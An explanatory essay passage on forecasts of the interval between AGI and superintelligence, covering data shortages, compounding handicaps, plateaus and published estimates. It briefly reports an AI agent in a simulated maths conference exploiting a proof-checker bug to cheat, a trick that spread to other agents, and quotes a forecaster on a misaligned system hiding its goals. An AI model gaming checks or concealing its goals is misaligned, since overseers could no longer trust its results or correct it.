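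Changing a model's weights during use raises two technical problems. New learning can overwrite old, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and a network trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton says the ideas behind continual backprop, a method he helped develop, can completely solve catastrophic forgetting. But the method, which keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units, was designed for the second problem.

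The other problem is that a live stream is hard to learn from. Each moment closely resembles the one before, so a network can shift too far towards whatever is happening now. Most reinforcement learning systems avoid this by storing past experience and training repeatedly on shuffled samples of it. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes how agents that learn without a store need more experience and become less stable. One remedy is to spread credit for a reward over the actions that led up to it. Another is to limit how much a single update can change the network.

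Learning without replay therefore saves memory and computing power but needs more experience, while EfficientZero does the reverse. Oak Lab's choice could work well in a simulator, where experience is easy to generate, but its founders want their agent to learn in the real world, where an hour of driving costs far more than the computing power needed to study it twice.

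## How large a gap between AGI and superintelligence does the argument predict?

As AI systems approach human level, developers run out of people to copy, which slows progress, and the systems begin to do AI research, which speeds it up. Whether superintelligence follows AGI within months or only after decades depends largely on which effect is bigger.

In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson roughly estimates the speed-up at the start of a software intelligence explosion. He places that start at the point when a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. Since people and AI systems are good at different things, he guesses that together they would supply about ten times as much thinking as the people alone. But research also needs computing power for experiments. If thinking accounts for half of research progress, ten times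 as much thinking would speed up software progress by a factor of 10^0.5, or about three.

To compare this with the loss of human examples, let s be the share of software progress that came from copying people, and x the speed-up from AI research. Once copying ends,

new pace = x × (1 − s)

as a multiple of the old pace. With x = 3, progress continues at the old pace if copying supplied two-thirds of it. If copying supplied half, progress speeds up by 50%. If it supplied 80%, progress slows to 60% of the old pace.

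Nobody has measured s. The speed-up may also arrive well before copying ends, because much of AI research is programming and experiments that a computer can check. METR's estimate that AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that the speed-up has begun.

### Methods that nobody has written about

Davidson describes another handicap besides the human-quality ceiling, which he calls the paradigm tax. A current model understands the Transformer because it trained on millions of tutorials, blog posts, programmers' questions and programs that use it. It needed so many because language models learn little from each example, training on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. If AI researchers invent a successor to the Transformer, no such material about it will exist.

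The company could add the inventor's own write-up to the next model's training data, but Davidson thinks a handful of papers would help much less than it seems. AI systems would have to generate a large and varied set of examples of the new method in use, which takes computing power, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text. So AI systems could match people at AI research, speed it up for a while, and then fall below human level again on the methods they had just invented. A company could avoid this problem by keeping its old methods, but it would give up the improvements.

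Davidson expects the tax to disappear late in an intelligence explosion, once AI systems learn from as few examples as people do. After that, they might have an advantage with new methods, because no person would have years of experience with those methods and thousands of copies of an AI system could practise them at once.

How much the tax slows progress depends on whether it takes a share of the work or a fixed amount of time. Suppose AI researchers are half as productive for the first six months after each new invention. The company then loses three months of progress per invention. That hardly matters if inventions would otherwise come every three years, but it matters a great deal if they would come every four months.

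### Does the handicap stay the same?

Davidson argues that the lack of human data will slow every step of an intelligence explosion by about the same proportion. In one of his examples, an explosion takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each stage takes 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months.

A longer series of stages shows how much depends on the word "same". Suppose the first stage takes 12 months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The ratio comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The group's later post, *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the ratio in the earlier model at about 66%. The table gives the length of each stage in months under different handicaps.

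| Stage | No handicap | Every stage 50% longer | Handicap multiplies by 1.5 at each stage | Six months added to every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 18 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 18 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 | 7.6 |
| Six stages together | 33 | 49 | 108 | 69 |
| All later stages included | 36 | 54 | No limit | No limit |

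With a constant handicap of 50%, the whole series takes 54 months instead of 36, and progress still accelerates. If the handicap compounds at 50% per stage, it exactly cancels the acceleration, and every stage takes 18 months. If it compounds at 20% per stage, the first three stages take 14.4, 11.5 and 9.2 months, and the whole series takes 72 months, twice the original. That is the longest delay that would not surprise Davidson.

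Davidson expects a constant handicap because a company can lose its supply of better human examples only once. Above human level, no step, early or late, can draw on them. This is convincing about the loss itself, but replacing the examples could become harder or easier from one stage to the next.

It might rise because someone has to check the replacements. Davidson expects human experts to help with demonstrations and tests until fairly deep into the explosion, but their help will become less useful as the systems move further beyond them. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this the evaluation problem. Once systems surpass people, researchers can no longer grade them against human solutions, and strong systems get good at exploiting any flaw in an automatic test. The paper describes a simulated mathematics conference in which one AI agent found a bug in the proof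 checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, although some reported the cheating and tried to organise a boycott.

The handicap might shrink because AI systems would also get better at making data, and would need less of it as they learned more from each example. Davidson also describes how the handicap could support his case. If data get gradually harder to improve as they approach the human-quality ceiling, the trend that forecasters extrapolate already includes a growing drag. Past the ceiling, the drag would stop growing, so progress would accelerate faster than the old trend implied.

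He leans towards a sudden change at the ceiling instead, because extracting knowledge that people already have is a different job from creating it. But different skills reach their ceilings at different times, so a gradual change is more plausible. The handicap would then grow until the last important skill passed its ceiling, and stay roughly constant after that. In the table, that means a few stages like those in the column of 18s, followed by acceleration, though nobody has data on how many such stages there would be.

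The last column describes delays, such as training, that take the same time however good the AI systems are. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth note that training each new generation of systems could take months, though they think companies may be able to work around this. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating training runs, because better software helps only after a company has trained a model with it. This made very fast intelligence explosions less likely in its forecasts.

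### Where the two-thirds comes from

The ratio between stages matters more than a constant handicap. Researchers often describe it with a number called r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The time for each doubling is then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

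If r = 2.4, each doubling takes about a third more work than the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes two-thirds as long. If r = 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out and the pace stays constant.

A shortage of computing power could lower r, because some improvements in AI software work better in larger training runs, and the runs hardly grow in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this might halve r and could "very plausibly block" an explosion, but he attributes it to a shortage of computing power, not of data. Halving r from 2.4 to 1.2 raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.89, so a series that starts with a 12-month stage takes 110 months instead of 36. A constant 50% data handicap adds only 18 months to the 36.

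*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more pessimistic. It calculates that the returns to research are about three times lower after accounting for the computing power that experiments need, which puts them below the level required for acceleration. It proposes one experiment that randomly varies researchers' computing budgets and another that measures how much of the gain in software efficiency comes from data. The second would also supply the missing value of s.

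The AI Futures Project has become less confident about its ratio. Its 2025 model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% were at least as explosive as the *AI 2027* model. The full model predicts faster progress than this because it also includes growing computing power and better coding.

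The group estimated how quickly research taste improves partly from how fast AI systems had crossed the human range on various measures. If the catch-up argument is right, this method is risky, because many systems crossed that range while they had people to copy, and the same speed might not continue past the best researchers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nobody had publicly studied how research taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

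In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimates after early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But newer models scored near chance in the test of whether they agreed with experts' choices between safety proposals. The results may differ because P-Zero's tasks had definite answers.

The model also assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, so it includes no separate slowdown from running out of human examples. Lifland guesses that adding one would slightly lengthen the time until AI automates coding.

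### A plateau and then a jump

Progress might instead stop near human level for a long time and then restart abruptly. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, has called this possibility an imitation plateau. A human mind is far simpler than the world it has to deal with, so a learning method too limited to make sense of the world directly might still learn to imitate a person and gain that person's ability to make sense of it.

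Such a system could come close to human level while its designers still lacked some idea needed to build general intelligence directly. It could work faster than a person and avoid careless mistakes, but more computing power would not make it much more capable. Businesses could automate a lot of work during this plateau, which would end when somebody, perhaps with the help of these systems, found the missing idea.

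*From AGI to ASI* discusses a related hypothesis by its co-author Alexander Lerchner, called the abstraction barrier. Current models learned concepts such as force and causality from human writing, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. The DeepMind researchers think the recent rapid rise in test scores probably reflects mastery of knowledge that people have already defined and can check. If so, AI may move past human reasoning more slowly than it approached it, as the catch-up argument also holds. A system that did form new concepts would have to test them against the physical world, where chemical reactions and biological processes take time. AI progress might then be limited by the speed of laboratory experiments.

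Recent results in mathematics are evidence against the strongest form of both ideas. *From AGI to ASI* gives as one example a computer-checked proof, found with AI, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Systems that learned from human mathematics can therefore reach results that people have not. But mathematics needs no laboratory, and a proof checker can confirm each step.

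Steven Byrnes also expects language models to level off until a more brain-like kind of AI replaces them. He thinks the last step to superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of research, which a team of 60 could do in six months if the work divided evenly.

His view and Kosoy's scenario imply very different gaps, though they largely agree about language models. If language models on a plateau already count as AGI, the gap lasts until someone has the missing idea, and nobody can say when that will be. If AGI means the first impressive brain-like system, the gap may be only months.

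A long plateau would also make the jump at the end larger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in its 2025 post that part of him expects a later explosion to be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold. If both continued through a five-year plateau, the developer who found the missing idea could run it with roughly 740 times as much computing power as at the start.

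### One year of data collection or many

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, expects a gap of years without a plateau, because AI systems need data that exist only once someone has used AI in real work. He guesses that without the internet, AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to develop, and he thinks most other kinds of work are in that position today.

Reed also points to how developers improve models now. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, has described an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects one failure in one leading model. Reed doubts that developers can reach superintelligence one failure at a time. He thinks an AI that improved only against tests in a data centre would learn to score well and would only appear to be approaching superintelligence. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher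 would probably be poor at inventing new paradigms, whereas Davidson expects such researchers to invent them.

Davidson does allow for some collection of real-world data. He writes that an intelligence explosion would make AI superhuman at AI research, while its abilities in distant parts of the economy might grow much more slowly. He guesses that AI would then learn most of the other jobs in competitive industries within a year. Since superintelligence means being far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, that learning time is part of the gap.

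So Davidson adds the delay for real-world data once, at the end, while Reed adds it at every stage. The last column of the table shows the difference. Adding six months to each of six stages makes 36 months of delay, and progress can never be faster than one stage every six months. Reed's position is strongest for skills such as running a company, where results take years to appear. It is weaker for AI research, because AI companies do that work on their own computers and can see exactly where their systems fail.

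### A million average geniuses

None of the delays described so far would stop a company from running more copies of a system it already has. *From AGI to ASI* describes a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and one route it describes is a group of human-level systems working together. It cites an estimate that the number of AI systems a developer can run grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company that could run 100,000 human-level systems could run more than 60 million two years later.

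This is also the paper's main reply to the finding that ideas get harder to find. The chip industry needed decades to multiply its researchers by 18. A company could get 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computing power from other uses, or within weeks by installing more. Without extra spending, the same increase would take a little over a year at the paper's estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as chips. The AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, so the argument applies only to the thinking part of research.

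The paper presents data shortages as a less serious obstacle than the catch-up argument does. It accepts that high-quality text may run out this decade, and that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output get worse. But if developers can scale up simulated and self-generated data as fast as everything else, the shortage will be "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". The paper gives no date for superintelligence and treats the size of each obstacle as an open question.

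More copies help with work that divides into parts, but much less with judgement, because copies of one model share its mistakes, just as the people in the majority votes shared a misconception. Sixty million competent researchers could try an enormous number of ideas, but they might all overlook the same good one.

### Published estimates of the interval

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the definition of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional. If the best person is four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence must be eight above the best. Ryan Greenblatt's definition of "strongly superhuman" requires only three.

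If computing power keeps growing at its recent pace and nothing else improves, the slower of his rates gives about four years for three standard deviations and about 11 years for eight. Two forecasters who agree on the pace of progress could therefore differ by seven years on the length of the gap if one uses three standard deviations and the other uses eight.

The published figures also start from different points. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding.

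| Forecaster | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | An explosion fits at least 3 years of AI progress into 1 year or less | About 60% |
| Forethought | An explosion fits at least 10 years of AI progress into 1 year or less | About 20% |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | From automated coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 30% |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | From automated coder to superintelligence in under 3 years | 60% |
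| Eli Lifland, 2026 interview | Median dates for AGI and for superintelligence | 2034–35 and about 2036 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers, then the best experts in every field | Within a couple of years, then by 2030 |

The Forethought figures come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which predates Davidson's essay on data. If a lack of data doubled the time an explosion takes, its three years of progress would take two years instead of one, which is still faster than the usual pace.

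Lifland warned against subtracting his median dates to find the typical gap between milestones. In the AXRP interview, his median dates for an automated coder and for AGI were about three years apart, yet his median for the interval between them was only about 1.25 years. This can happen because, when estimates are lopsided, the median of their total can differ from the sum of their medians. Suppose an automated coder arrives in 1, 2 or 5 years and AGI follows 1, 2 or 5 years later, all equally likely and independent. Each median is 2 years, but the median of the total is 6, so the median dates are 4 years apart even though the median interval is 2. On Lifland's view, the typical gap between AGI and superintelligence is therefore probably shorter than the one or two years between his median dates.

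His definition of AGI is also demanding, requiring a system at least as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task. A system that only matched capable people would arrive earlier, so the gap between it and superintelligence would be longer.

Patel's two dates imply at most about two years between matching the best AI researchers and matching the best experts in every field. His second milestone is close to Lifland's AGI, so those two years come before the gap as Lifland defines it. In a debate Patel hosted in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That is mainly a forecast of when AI will match people, and it doesn't cover how long the next step would take.

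None of these estimates includes a separate penalty for running out of human examples. The largest penalty that would not surprise Davidson is a doubling, which would stretch the one or two years between Lifland's median dates to two to four years. On the published numbers, the catch-up argument lengthens the gap by a few years at most. A gap of decades would require something more, such as a handicap that keeps growing or a plateau that can't be passed without a new idea.

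### What the gap would mean for safety

Kokotajlo thinks a gap of a few months would be far too short to make superintelligence safe. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that a capable system with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Researchers therefore couldn't rely on finding each fault in testing and fixing it before the next system. They might also go through several paradigm changes and have to stop and restart training several times. Safety measures also use computing power, which adds time. He expects the work to take more than a year, and isn't sure that a decade would be enough if humans did it alone.

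In Davidson's example, doubling a five-month explosion makes it ten months, which still falls short of that. Reed's gap of years would come closer. Transformer reports that some people who expect a fast explosion would welcome such a delay because it would give people more time to prepare.

Kokotajlo's group wants to slow AI progress deliberately rather than depend on a natural slowdown. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China that would spread the last steps to superintelligence over about a decade. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI matched the top human experts, and superintelligence would follow in 2040. During the pause, a huge number of these systems, each thinking perhaps 100 times as fast as a person, would work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks they could plausibly solve it in a few years if they were trustworthy. The group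 puts the chance of such an agreement at 5% to 20%.

The plan includes a safeguard against the same build-up of computing power that would make a plateau end abruptly. If the agreement collapsed after several years, companies would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The group therefore wants countries to agree in advance to destroy the data centres built since the deal.

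Reed instead argues that if superintelligence needs years of use in real workplaces, governments that watch only what AI companies do internally are looking in the wrong place. Firms and countries with data about real work would also have more bargaining power than they realise.
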